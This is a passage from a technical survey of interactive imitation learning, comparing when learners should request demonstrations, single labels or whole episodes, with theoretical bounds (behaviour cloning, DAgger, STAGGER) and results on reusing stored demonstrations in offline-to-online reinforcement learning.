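Rigter and colleagues compared the rule with a simpler plan in which a person gives a fixed number of demonstrations and the learner does every later episode alone. The simulations used recorded human demonstrations, and the table gives the average total cost over 15 runs:

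| Simulated task | Cost-based rule | Fixed number of demonstrations first |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block, 1,200 episodes | 758 to 820, depending on α | 934 to 1,029, depending on the number |
| Driving through a gap, 400 episodes | 358 to 438, depending on α | 349 to 517, depending on the number |

In the driving task, collecting 130 demonstrations at the start gave the lowest cost of all. Rigter and colleagues think the learner could master this simple task from demonstrations alone, so collecting them early was worthwhile. But collecting 70 at the start gave the highest of these costs, and a user wouldn't know the right number in advance.

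As expected, the average number of demonstrations in block pushing rose from 281 to 421 when the cost of a failure rose from 3 to 7. However, the rule accounts only for the cost of the coming episode, not for what the learner would gain from a demonstration. The demonstrations may still be more useful than average, because they come from starts where the learner tends to fail. When Rigter and colleagues limited both methods to 120 demonstrations, the learner that received them all at the beginning did better early on, but the learner that used the rule reached a high success rate sooner.

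Another test of the rule used a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door. Across 400 episodes, each method used 142 demonstrations. The total cost was 442 with the rule and 517 when the demonstrations came first, which works out to 60 and 75 failures respectively. Each method was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. The costs omit the time a person spends waiting in case the robot asks for a demonstration.

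### Asking for a path to an unfamiliar state

EARLY and the cost-based rule both evaluate the learner by what happens on or near its own routes. In a long task, the learner may never get far enough to reveal what it can't do. In *Exploration from Demonstration for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz, 2016), the learner asks for a path, usually shorter than a full episode, from a state it knows well to one it needs to explore.

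Their learner estimates values with a linear formula, so they could adapt two statistics from linear regression. *Leverage* measures how unusual a state-action pair is compared with those the learner has already tried:

h = x (XᵀX)⁻¹ xᵀ

The row x contains the features of the pair, and the rows of X contain the features of all pairs so far. If every pair had its own feature, h would be one divided by the number of times the learner had tried that pair, so the cut-off of 0.5 would pick out pairs tried only once or twice. *Discrepancy* is the temporal-difference error divided by an estimate of its normal spread, with a cut-off of 2. When either measure exceeds its cut-off, the learner finds a state of average leverage in the current episode and asks for a path from there to the new state. It then practises alone for a fixed period to avoid constantly interrupting the person.

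Subramanian and colleagues tested this in Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses rows of traffic. The learner first requested paths to the lower rows, and later requested paths further up. In one example, it asked how to get from about row 8 to row 4 of an 18-row map. Two people gave between 5 and 30 demonstrations, depending on the size of the map, in at most 15 minutes. The learner found the optimal policy in fewer episodes than one that received demonstrations from start to goal, and the advantage grew with the size of the map. It also did better than a learner that had no demonstrations and explored wherever temporal-difference errors were large.

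The learner uses the paths only to guide exploration, so they don't have to be examples of good play. It sometimes even asked for the frog to move away from the goal. On the smallest map, the learner needed 2,560 episodes with a perfect simulated demonstrator and 2,648 with one that acted randomly 30% of the time. With 50% random actions, it needed 5,102, still fewer than the 6,570 it needed when exploring at random without a demonstrator. A behaviour-cloning learner would have copied the random actions as if they were correct.

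Because the cut-offs are fixed, requests stop once the learner has visited enough states and predicts their values well. Random rewards can interfere with this. Subramanian and colleagues adapted a gridworld from Gehring and Precup in which leaving certain squares gives a random reward between −12 and 10. Subramanian and colleagues treat the high discrepancy in these squares as a reason to explore them further, whereas Gehring and Precup treat large errors there as a reason to stay away. The learner needs some visits to estimate the average reward, but after that Gehring and Precup have the better argument, since no demonstration can make a random reward predictable.

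### Choosing the most informative start

All these methods give the learner a reward or tell it whether an episode succeeded. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner has neither and tries to infer the expert's reward from the expert's behaviour. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the start from which the expert's trajectory should reveal most. The learner begins with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it after each demonstration. The method requires a known model of the environment and assumes that the expert usually picks good actions, with a known amount of randomness.

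For each possible start s₀, the learner imagines the trajectories τ that an expert would produce under each reward r it still considers possible. It then calculates the *expected information gain*:

I(s₀) = E_r E_τ [ln p(τ | r, s₀) − ln p(τ | s₀)]

The first probability is the trajectory's probability under one particular reward, and the second is the average of that probability over all possible rewards. The gain is large when different rewards would lead the expert to behave in clearly different ways. Active DQN uses the same quantity to measure disagreement among its heads, with heads in place of possible rewards and single actions in place of whole trajectories.

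Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that mud is harmless or harmful. From start A, the expert would cross the mud with probability 0.9 if it is harmless and 0.1 if it is harmful. From start B, the expert would take each of two equally good dry routes with probability 0.5 in either case. The learner is equally unsure which way the expert will go from A and from B, but a demonstration from A has an expected gain of 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368, while one from B has an expected gain of zero.

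An earlier method by Kweon and colleagues ignores this difference and picks the starting state where the expert's actions are least predictable. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a gridworld with a "jail" square that nobody can leave. No action there is better than another, so the expert acts at random, and the method requested a demonstration from the jail every time. It learned nothing useful, while the methods based on information gain found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

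A learner that only wants to act well doesn't need to know the reward exactly. If it already knows to avoid lava, it gains nothing by finding out precisely how bad lava is. Bajgar and colleagues therefore propose a second measure, PAC-EIG. For every state and every alternative action, it classifies the learner's planned action as correct, approximately correct or wrong, according to how much value the learner would lose by not taking the alternative. With E standing for all these classifications and D for the demonstrations so far, the learner picks the start that maximises

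I(τ; E | s₀, D)

This is the information the trajectory is expected to provide about E. "Approximately correct" means a loss of at most (1 − γ)ε, where γ is the discount factor and ε is the total loss the user will accept.

The measure comes with a guarantee about reaching a policy that is *probably approximately correct* (PAC), which means that its expected return is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as no policy meets this standard, there must be a state where the learner has a substantial chance of choosing a clearly worse action. An expert would tend to act differently there depending on whether the learner's choice is right, so watching the expert provides at least a certain minimum of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite and shrinks on average by at least this minimum with each query, so the process has to end. With |S| states,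 |A| actions and an expert who follows the best actions more closely as β increases, the expected number of queries is at most

4h |A|² (|A| − 1)³ |S| / (δ (1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))²)

where h, the initial uncertainty, is at most ln 3 · |S| |A| (|A| − 1).

The limit is far too high to use for planning. It is about 15 trillion queries for 64 states, five actions, β = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1. In a test on a grid of 100 squares with two possible starts, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the ε = δ = 0.1 standard within 50 single-action queries. The proof is also for single-action queries. It extends to trajectories because a trajectory includes the expert's action at the start, so it is at least as informative as that action alone. But the proof doesn't show that the additional steps are worth the demonstrator's time.

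### Choosing the environment as well

A learner may be able to change more than where an episode starts. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses among environments that have the same reward but work differently, such as mazes with different walls. The aim is to learn a reward that also leads to good behaviour in other environments. The learner first goes through the environments in turn to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the environment that should add most to what it knows. After the first phase, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations.

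With 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. When such a maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good. The expert's actions are unpredictable there, as they are in the jail, but they give information about many squares at once. Both this method and that of Bajgar and colleagues have so far worked only in small environments with a finite number of states.

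### One trajectory or several single actions

Information gain can also measure the value of a single action, and *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare single actions with whole trajectories in two kinds of gridworld with simulated experts. With the same number of queries, the learner learned more from trajectories. But the trajectories averaged 8.8 steps, and when the learner could ask for 8.8 single actions in place of each trajectory, it learned more from the single actions. It could request them in the most informative states, while much of a trajectory passed through states where it had little left to learn.

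The better choice therefore depends on the cost ratio C, the cost of one requested label relative to one recorded step. Single actions are better when C is 1, because 8.8 of them cost as much as one trajectory, and the trajectory is better when C is 8.8, because it then costs the same as a single action. The break-even point lies between these values and depends on how the information is distributed across states. In the gridworld with mud, water and lava, nearly all the information came from a few states, and the learner gained almost as much from one well-chosen action as from a trajectory. Single actions would be the better choice there at almost any C below 8.8.

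## What theory says about the cost of episodes and of single labels

Learning theorists look for a break-even point between episodes and single labels that holds beyond particular gridworlds. They prove upper bounds on how much less reward per episode a learner earns than the demonstrator after a given amount of teaching.

For more than a decade, these limits favoured labels on the learner's own states. If a policy can lose at most one point per step, Ross and colleagues' limit on the loss from cloning is H²ε points, where H is the number of steps (the T of earlier formulas) and ε is the error rate in the demonstrator's states. A policy with error rate ε in the states it visits itself, where DAgger collects its labels, loses at most μHε points. The factor μ is the *recoverability* of the task, the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator acts from then on. When the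 demonstrator can undo any mistake within a few steps, μ is small and the loss grows only in proportion to H. With H = 100, ε = 0.001 and μ = 5, the limits are 10 points for cloning and half a point for DAgger.

Both formulas take an error rate as given. They don't show how many episodes or labels a learner needs to reach it, and that number changes the comparison.

### Why episode length matters less than it seemed

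Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, calculate what behaviour cloning can achieve with n recorded episodes. They assume that the demonstrator is deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same state, and that the demonstrator's policy is one of those the learner can represent. The set of these policies is Π, and |Π| is their number. The learner trains with *logarithmic loss*, a penalty of −log p when it gave the demonstrated action probability p, which is already common practice. If the total reward of an episode always lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner loses at most

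8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The number of policies matters little because only its logarithm appears, which is 13.8 for a million policies and 27.6 for a trillion. H appears only through R. If every step can earn a point, R equals H, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode instead of its square.

When all the policies in Π are deterministic, a short argument gives nearly the same result:

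1. Suppose a policy departs from the demonstrator at least once in a share p of the demonstrator's episodes. The chance that n recordings reveal no departure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn).
2. The chance that any policy this bad fits all the recordings is then at most |Π|e^(−pn). Setting this equal to δ gives p = log(|Π|/δ)/n.
3. Until its first departure, the learner passes through the same states as the demonstrator would. It therefore departs in the same share p of its own episodes, and each of those costs at most R. The loss is at most R log(|Π|/δ)/n.

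The older limit of H²ε is still correct, but in the tasks where the loss reaches it, a learner that fits its recordings can't have a large ε. The loss gets that high only if nearly every mistake ruins a different episode, so the fraction of episodes with a mistake is about Hε. Mistakes that widespread show up in the recordings, and training removes them until Hε falls to about log|Π|/n.

Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on this rate in general, even if μ is 1. Their proof uses a task with only two states. In an invented version of it, each episode starts in one of two rooms and stays there. In each room, one of two buttons earns a point per step, and the second room comes up on average once in n episodes. After n episodes, the learner has about a 37% chance of never having seen the second room. It then has to guess the button, and a wrong guess loses all H points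 whenever that room comes up, so the average loss is of the order of H/n. Labels on the learner's own rollouts don't help, because those rollouts reach the second room just as rarely.

The result has an exception: if a learner trains a separate policy for each step of the episode, DAgger's guarantee is better than cloning's by a factor of about R/μ. But almost all practical learners use one policy throughout. If the demonstrator's choices vary at random, the guaranteed loss shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. Interaction can't improve on that rate in general either.

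### Counting labels instead of episodes

In the two-room task, all 100 steps of an episode give the learner the same information, which button to press. Counting episodes hides this redundancy, so Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, uses only one label per rollout. In each round, the learner runs its current policy, picks one of the visited states at random, asks for the demonstrator's action there and updates the policy immediately. After training, it keeps all the policies and draws one at random for each new episode.

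After N labels, the loss is at most

μH (log B + 2 log(1/δ)) / N

where B is the number of policies, the same quantity as |Π|. The term with δ allows for bad luck, and the rest follows from a voting argument. Suppose that all B policies are deterministic and start with one vote each, and that the learner acts at each step on a vote drawn at random. A label eliminates every policy that would have acted differently. If a share q of the votes agreed with the demonstrator, a share q survives. The demonstrator's own policy is never eliminated, so the product of all these shares can't fall below 1/B, and the sum of log(1/q) over all labels can't exceed log B. The learner's chance of acting wrongly in the queried state was 1 − q, which is no more than log(1/q). Its chances of error therefore add up to at most log B over the whole of training, an average of log B / N per state. Multiplying by H steps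 and μ points per mistake gives the limit.

In Li and Zhang's analysis, labeling whole rollouts, as in the original DAgger, takes about H times as many labels as asking for one label at a time, because the learner can't react until it has all H labels.

The break-even point follows from spending the same budget both ways. At a cost ratio of C, N labels cost as much as CN recorded state-action pairs, or CN/H episodes. Leaving out constants and δ, the two limits are:

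- Single labels: μH log B / N
- Recorded episodes: R log B / (CN/H) = RH log B / (CN)

The first is smaller when C is below R/μ. With H = 100, R = 100 and μ = 5, the break-even point is C = 20. The table below gives the limits for a budget equal to the cost of 200 recorded episodes, or 20,000 state-action pairs, and a million policies:

| Cost ratio C | Labels the budget buys | Limit on the loss with single labels | Limit on the loss with 200 episodes |
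|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0.3 points | 6.9 points |
| 5 | 4,000 | 1.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
| 40 | 500 | 13.8 points | 6.9 points |

If a recorded step takes 0.3 seconds of the demonstrator's time, a ratio of 20 corresponds to 6 seconds per label. Recorded episodes would be the better choice if each answer took 12 seconds, as in the invented comparison near the start.

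### How far to trust the break-even point

Li and Zhang claim an advantage only when C is far below R/μ, partly because R/μ leaves out constant factors. With the constants from the two theorems and δ = 0.05, the break-even point in the example would be about 140 instead of 20.

A more serious problem is that both formulas are upper limits. A method can do much better than its limit, and then the comparison means little. Two invented tasks illustrate this. Both have H = 100, R = 100 and μ = 1, so R/μ is 100. In the first, the two-room task, a whole episode is worth a single label, so the true break-even point is about 100. In the second, each step presents a new situation drawn at random from a large collection, whatever the learner did before. Every recorded pair is then as informative as a requested label, so labels are never the better choice if C is above 1. Real tasks lie somewhere between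 the two, and R and μ alone aren't enough to determine where. Li and Zhang note that nobody has yet proved the minimum number of single labels a learner needs across general tasks. In their simulated control tasks, with C = 1, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than cloning needed recorded pairs.

The recoverability μ is also a worst case over all states and actions. In the vehicle task of Hou and colleagues, total rewards range over about 2,200 points. A single wrong turn beside an obstacle can turn a success worth 1,000 into a crash worth −1,000, so μ is close to 2,000. The ratio R/μ is then about 1.1, and single labels have almost no advantage under the formula, even if only a few states on the map are that dangerous. DAgger's early success in the kart game fits the theory better, if falling off the track only delayed the driver.

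The analysis also leaves out the effort of running rollouts. STAGGER needs a new rollout for every label, so the 4,000 labels in the table's second row require up to 400,000 environment steps and, on a real robot, up to 4,000 scene resets.

### A few episodes and a few labels

A learner can use both episodes and single labels. Li and Zhang's WARM-STAGGER starts with recorded episodes, discards every policy that contradicts them, and runs STAGGER on the rest. The guaranteed limit on its loss is the smaller of two terms, one for each kind of data. The term for labels improves on STAGGER's because there are fewer policies left to choose from. The term for episodes can be up to H times as large as plain cloning's, although Li and Zhang conjecture that a better proof would remove this factor.

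This guarantee only covers the risk that combining the two does harm. To show that it can do good, Li and Zhang construct a task modelled on driving along a cliff edge:

- On the edge, any wrong action sends the agent over the cliff for the rest of the episode.
- The right action usually keeps it on the edge, but occasionally it slides onto a safe slope.
- On the slope, the right action leads back to the edge, and a wrong one leads to a rest area.
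- The agent can leave the rest area only with one particular action. The demonstrator never goes there, so no recording shows it.

A learner trained only on episodes soon learns what to do on the edge. But the slope has many more states, and wherever the recordings don't cover it, the learner ends up stuck in the rest area. A learner that starts with single labels falls off the cliff almost at once in its early rollouts, so most of the states it could ask about are at the bottom, where no action helps. A learner that starts with a few episodes can stay on the edge until it slides onto the slope, where it may take a wrong turn and get stuck. It then spends most of the rollout in the rest area, so a state picked at random is probably the one it needs to ask about.

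Li and Zhang's proof gives specific numbers. For episodes of 100 steps, 200 states on the edge and 32,000 on the slope, they are as follows:

| Teaching | Result, with a probability of at least one half | Cost at C = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 200 episodes | Loses at least 50 of 100 points | Under 20,000 |
| Up to 1,666 single labels | Loses at least 50 of 100 points | Up to 8,330 |
| 17 episodes and at most 3 labels | Matches the demonstrator's score | At most 1,715 |

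At C = 1, the combination would cost up to 1,703, and the proof would no longer show that it costs less than single labels at this size. The task also makes generalising unusually hard, because it has at least 1,000 possible actions and the learner guesses at random in every state without a label. A real learner would apply what it learned on one part of the slope to the rest and need far fewer episodes. Even so, it seems sound to start with episodes, which get the learner safely to the places where it makes informative mistakes, and to give labels afterwards.

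### When the learner can't copy the demonstrator

So far, we have assumed that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly. A robot often can't, for example because the demonstrator sees things its camera misses. Foster and colleagues show that the old, steep dependence on episode length can then return. If even the best available policy errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's states, cloning can lose about RHε, no matter how many episodes it gets. With R = H = 100 and ε = 0.001, the loss is about 10 points.

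DAgger's guarantee in this situation is nominally better, at about μHε, but its ε is a different quantity, the error of the best available policy in the states the learner visited *during training*. If early rollouts reached unusual states, this error can be large, and a policy that fits those states may perform the task poorly.

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey and colleagues describe a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a dirt road. A poor initial policy takes the dirt road. The demonstrator labels that one decision as wrong, then labels hundreds of later states with the best way to drive on dirt. If the learner already drives well on dirt, its actions match nearly all of the demonstrator's labels, so training on them is likely to change its policy very little.

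Their theorem makes this exact in a task with three left-or-right decisions, for a learner that has only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The demonstrator says left at the start, but a robot that tries to go left slips to the right a quarter of the time. For both later decisions, the demonstrator says whichever side the robot ended up on after the first. "Always left" therefore makes half a mistake per episode on average, and "always right" makes one.

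With enough demonstrated episodes, the learner settles on "always left", because left makes up five sixths of the demonstrator's actions. But if it switches to labels on its own states after only a few episodes, it can get stuck on "always right". This happens if more than three quarters of those episodes slipped to the right, because most of the labels are then "right". Each of the learner's rollouts then adds one label for left and two for right, so the majority grows and further labels never change the policy. The probability of this is 1 in 4 after one initial episode, 1 in 64 after five and about 1 in 2,400 after ten.

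The theorem is consistent with Li and Zhang's, since a learner whose policy could depend on the state would correct the first decision as soon as it saw the label. It is also consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which allows for the fact that even the best policy is wrong a third of the time on the states visited. In practice, as in the cliff task, a learner should have enough episodes before it starts to ask about its own states.

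More recently, researchers have looked for conditions under which interaction reliably helps a limited learner. Foster and colleagues give a two-step example in which the demonstrator's first action follows a complicated random pattern. Cloning has to learn the whole pattern, while DAgger can ignore it and learn the simple second action that corrects any first action. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) generalize this idea in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* Their algorithm, OVI, needs to represent only the demonstrator's value function, meaning how much reward the demonstrator would collect after each action. This can be much simpler than the policy. For example, a driver who picks between two equally good routes on a whim is hard to predict, but the values of the routes are easy to learn.

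Viano and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, any method limited to recorded episodes needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the demonstrator's policy. The guarantee for OVI is still far from practical, because the number of queries grows with the fifth power of H and increases 16-fold when the permitted loss is halved. According to *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), a reasonable number of demonstrations can be enough for a limited learner, but without some structure in the task, no computationally efficient algorithm can find the policy, even if the learner may query the demonstrator.

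### Demonstrators who slip and actions that are never exact

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a faultless demonstrator. In its model, the demonstrator takes a random action instead of the intended one with probability η at each step, and the learner has to perform as well as the demonstrator would without these slips. With η = 0.05 and episodes of H = 100 steps, only 0.6% of recorded episodes contain no slip. The others lead to situations that a faultless demonstrator might never face, so they provide less and less information about the later steps of a clean run. When the learner acts and the demonstrator only labels, a slip spoils one label but doesn't affect the states that follow.

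The number of recorded episodes the learner needs grows with (1 − η)^−(H+2), a factor of about 190 here, and Sriraman and colleagues prove that such exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. For labelled rollouts, the factor is about 1.1 if the underlying policy is deterministic and the slips are spread evenly over ten actions. This difference is the strongest theoretical argument for interaction so far. But it assumes that people slip equally often when performing a task and when labelling somebody else's attempt, and Kelly and colleagues expect people to do worse when labelling. The demonstrator also has to label the entire rollout in each round, which costs C times as much as a recorded episode.

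The argument for cloning also fails for continuous actions, such as steering angles, because it counts episodes in which the learner never departs from the demonstrator, and a learner that predicts an angle is always slightly off. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that these small errors can grow exponentially over an episode, even in smooth systems that are easy to control. The paper's remedy still records whole episodes but adds noise to the controls while the demonstrator is performing, so that the recordings include small deviations and the responses to them. More noise covers more states but also makes the learned policy less accurate. With this remedy, whole episodes can supply some of the recoveries for which DAgger needs labels.

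### What the comparisons leave out

When Foster and colleagues compare methods per episode, an interactive episode is a rollout by the learner in which the demonstrator labels every state. Li and Zhang call the source of these labels a *trajectory-wise demonstration oracle*, which is easy to mistake for a person giving a demonstration, but the demonstrator only labels states and does not perform the task. When C is above 1, counting such a rollout as equal to a recorded episode favours interaction, yet interaction still does no better in general.

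Neither analysis covers a learner that chooses where a demonstration starts, as EARLY does. The recorded episodes start wherever the task does. In the two-room task, a learner that could request an episode from the rare room would need only one. Foster and colleagues prove something similar for rollouts. They add a state that the demonstrator never visits, but where the demonstrator's action would reveal which of two policies is right. A learner that deliberately visits this state identifies the right policy within a few episodes, while cloning and DAgger do no better than before. The results against interaction therefore apply to learners that do not choose which situations they encounter, a restriction that methods for choosing queries are designed to remove.

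C is the only term that represents the human. A user can raise it to account for the time it takes to switch to an unfamiliar situation, but C is a single number, so it can't reflect that the tenth label from one rollout takes less effort than the first. The theory handles mistakes even less well, because Li and Zhang's guarantee assumes that every label is correct. The timing of takeovers also matters, since *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) finds that late takeovers can significantly degrade the learned policy. The person then has to keep intervening until one takeover comes early enough to show how to avoid the original error.

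## When stored demonstrations stay useful as the learner's behaviour changes

A demonstration takes up the demonstrator's time once, but the learner can train on the recording repeatedly. Researchers disagree about how much the recording is worth as the learner's behaviour changes. *Active Learning from Demonstration for Robust Autonomous Navigation* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) presents a method for choosing episodes. Hou and colleagues, who developed EARLY, criticise it for turning the choice into supervised learning on *offline data*, meaning data recorded before training. They write that this "may not be valid for sequential decision making", because the states a learner visits shift as its policy changes.

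### What the 2012 method did

In one method for robots that navigate varied terrain, the learner picks a start and a goal and asks the expert for a route between them. Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014), in *Active Imitation Learning*, describe two ways of picking the pair. In *novelty reduction*, the learner looks for a pair where the expert's likely route crosses terrain the learner hasn't seen. In *uncertainty reduction*, it looks for a pair where it is unsure which route is best. Silver and colleagues report that both led to better generalisation with less work for the expert.

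This learner doesn't predict steering actions. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how costly the expert considers each kind of terrain, and a planning program then finds the cheapest route. The same three researchers had explained this kind of learning two years earlier, in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010), where they used it on an off-road vehicle called Crusher. For each recorded route, the learner repeats these steps:

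1. It plans its own route between the same two points, using its current terrain costs.
2. It compares the two routes. Terrain that its own route crosses more often should cost more, and terrain that the expert's route crosses more often should cost less.
3. It trains a model to predict these corrections from the features of the terrain, and adjusts the costs.

Suppose an expert drives 30 metres over grass to avoid 10 metres of bushes. If the learner starts with equal costs per metre for both, it plans a route straight through the bushes. It then raises the cost of bushes and lowers the cost of grass until a metre of bushes costs more than three times as much as a metre of grass, at which point its route matches the expert's.

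Hou and colleagues describe the formulation correctly, because the third step is supervised learning. But the corrections depend on the learner's current route. The learner recalculates them whenever the costs change, so it always compares the same recordings with its latest route. This requires no driving, because the planner can find the new route on a stored map. The learner also judges novelty and uncertainty by what it currently knows.

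Errors also do less harm here than in behaviour cloning. A vehicle that leaves its route can plan a new one with the same terrain costs, so it doesn't need an example for every position. It can still encounter terrain that no recording covers, but novelty reduction is designed to find such terrain. As with the starting states in EARLY, the possible requests stay the same throughout training and only the learner's need for them changes.

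The objection is stronger when the vehicle depends on its own sensors, because the recordings then show the terrain only as it looked from the expert's route. In the 2010 version for such data, the learner plans a new route from each point the expert passed but never drives that route to see what would come into view. If a mistake takes the vehicle somewhere with a different view, the recordings may not help.

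The method also needs a model of how the vehicle moves and a fast planner, which Judah and colleagues consider unrealistic for many tasks. A learner like EARLY's has neither, so it has to run new episodes to find out where its policy leads. Hou and colleagues therefore have a good reason not to use the 2012 method for their own learner, but despite their objection, the method could still be valid for route planning on a known map.

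### What changes and what doesn't

A recorded transition gives the state the vehicle was in, the action it took, the reward it received and the state it reached. If the task and the dynamics stay fixed, that record stays accurate regardless of who was driving. The expert's action also remains a correct action for that state. WARM-STAGGER relies on this when it uses recordings to rule out policies.

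Even in a fixed task, a stored demonstration can mislead the learner, because the expert's actions depended on what the expert knew at the time. An expert might drive into a valley, find it blocked and turn back. The recording then seems to show that driving in and out is the best route. Silver and colleagues accept some errors of this kind, because asking experts to record their intended route at every moment would be tedious and expensive.

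How much a state should count in training depends on how often the learner reaches it, so this changes as the learner's behaviour changes. In the invented example below, every stored label is correct, and within each part of the map the learner's error rate is the same for stored and new states.

| Part of the map | Learner's error rate | Share of stored states | Share of states the learner visits now |
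|---|---|---|---|
| Open stretch | 1% | 90% | 60% |
| Entrance to a gap | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Beside a wall | 50% | 1% | 30% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **2.3%** | **16.6%** |

Based on the stored data, the learner appears to be wrong about once in 43 steps, but it is actually wrong about once in six. Giving each stored state beside a wall 30 times its normal weight could correct the estimate. However, this correction needs stored states beside a wall, and a set of 1,000 states would contain only ten, so chance alone could easily shift the corrected estimate by five percentage points.

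Old data can also make a learner look worse than it is. Suppose the demonstrator labels 1,000 of the states the learner currently visits, and these are added to the 1,000 it already had. After retraining, the learner's error rate is 20% beside walls, 5% at gaps and 1% elsewhere, and it spends only 2% of its time beside walls and 9% at gaps. Its real error rate is therefore about 1.7%, but its error rate on the combined data is 4.3%, because those data still include many wall states from when it drove badly.

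The learner's uncertainty changes with every update, and so does the value of repeating an old request. An episode that filled a gap an hour ago might add almost nothing if the learner requested it again. But a stored demonstration can also become more useful. A recording of the last few metres before the goal is of little use to a policy that always crashes halfway, but becomes useful once the policy can reach them. So it makes sense to keep old demonstrations even when the scores that led to them are out of date.

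### Learning from somebody else's experience

Reinforcement learners such as soft actor-critic can use old transitions because their updates are *off-policy*, meaning that the data can come from a different policy than the one they are improving. For a recorded step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the learner moves its estimate of Q(s, a) towards

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The recording supplies only s, a, r and s′. The action a′ is the one the learner's *current* policy would choose in s′, so it may differ from what the expert did there.

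Suppose a recorded step has a reward of −1, and γ is 0.99. Early in training, the learner would steer into a wall from s′ and values that action at −900, so the target y is −892. Later, it has learned to drive through the gap and values its next action at 950, so the same recorded step gives a target of about 940.

The designer also has to choose how often the learner trains on demonstrated steps and how often on its own. If 60 demonstrations contain 3,000 steps and the learner has stored 40,000 of its own, a random batch of 256 steps from a shared buffer contains only about 18 from the demonstrator. EARLY's separate buffers supply 128 each, so the learner trains on each demonstrated step about 13 times as often as on each of its own. Hou and colleagues also tried prioritised replay, a common method that draws steps with large temporal-difference errors more often, but it didn't improve performance.

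EARLY keeps every demonstration until training ends and deletes the learner's oldest rollouts when their buffer is full. Old rollouts are also still accurate, but they are easy to replace, and newer ones better reflect where the learner goes now. Splitting each batch equally between demonstrations and rollouts has a drawback early in training. If the first demonstration has 50 steps, those steps fill half of every batch until the next demonstration arrives. The split also stays fixed regardless of how much the demonstrator's states overlap with the learner's.

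### Actions that nobody tried

The formula for y can go wrong when the current policy picks an action a′ that is missing from the data, because the network's value for a′ is then an untested estimate. Suppose the expert's action in s′ is worth 900, but the network assigns 950 to a turn towards the wall that would end in a crash. The policy picks the turn, and the target becomes about 940 instead of 890. The error then spreads to earlier states as the learner updates their values. A learner that can act will eventually try the turn, crash and correct its estimate, but one that trains only on recordings has no such way to correct it.

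*Offline reinforcement learning* methods, which train only on recordings, guard against this. CQL and its variant Cal-QL lower the values of actions missing from the data, while IQL keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. These precautions can cause problems once the learner starts to act.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, explain how this happens. The first rollouts reach states and actions outside the recordings, where the value estimates are too low. If the vehicle makes a good move into a position worth 800 but the cautious estimate is 100, the target for the move is 98, and the learner lowers its estimate of a good action. That low value then lowers the targets for earlier steps. Before the estimates recover, the policy can lose what it had learned.

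### Keeping or discarding old data

Zhou and colleagues trained learners on offline data, then continued training with only the new experience each learner collected. In a simulated kitchen task, the success rates of CQL and IQL fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate recovered but had difficulty rising above its starting level. All three methods worked as intended when they also kept training on the offline data.

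The researchers then varied the share of old data in each batch between 0% and 25%. With less old data, the temporal-difference error on the old states grew much larger, while the error on the new states stayed small in every case. Measuring the error only on recent experience would have missed this increase. This is the reverse of the wall example, in which the old data hid an error in the new states.

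Keeping the data can also slow learning. In three environments, Cal-QL with its old data learned more slowly than RLPD, a method that skips pre-training and takes half of each batch from offline data and half from its own experience, as EARLY does. Zhou and colleagues attribute the problem to continuing to train on old data with a cautious offline method. The comparison fits that explanation better than their broader conclusion that keeping offline data hurts in the long run, because RLPD keeps the data too.

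*Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning* (WSRL) discards the recordings but keeps the policy and value estimates learned from them. It first runs the pre-trained policy for 5,000 steps without changing it and stores the results. These steps give the value network data from the states the policy actually visits, before any updates can damage the policy. WSRL then trains with ordinary soft actor-critic, without artificially low values for unfamiliar actions.

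WSRL still got worse at the start of training but recovered quickly. Across seven simulated tasks, it learned much faster than most methods that had no access to the old data, and it usually matched or beat those that kept it. In tests that changed one part of WSRL at a time, removing the 5,000 steps made it perform worse or less consistently in three environments. These new steps, which came from the learner's current behaviour, also worked better than the same number of old transitions and better than keeping the whole offline dataset.

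In a test on a real robot arm, the task was to insert a block with pegs into a frame:

| Method | Use of about 17,000 old transitions | Training time on the robot | Successes in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal-QL, offline only | Pre-training | None | 13 |
| WSRL | Pre-training, then discarded | 18 minutes, including 11 for the first 5,000 steps | 20 |
| SERL, based on RLPD | Kept in the replay buffer | 50 minutes | 0 |

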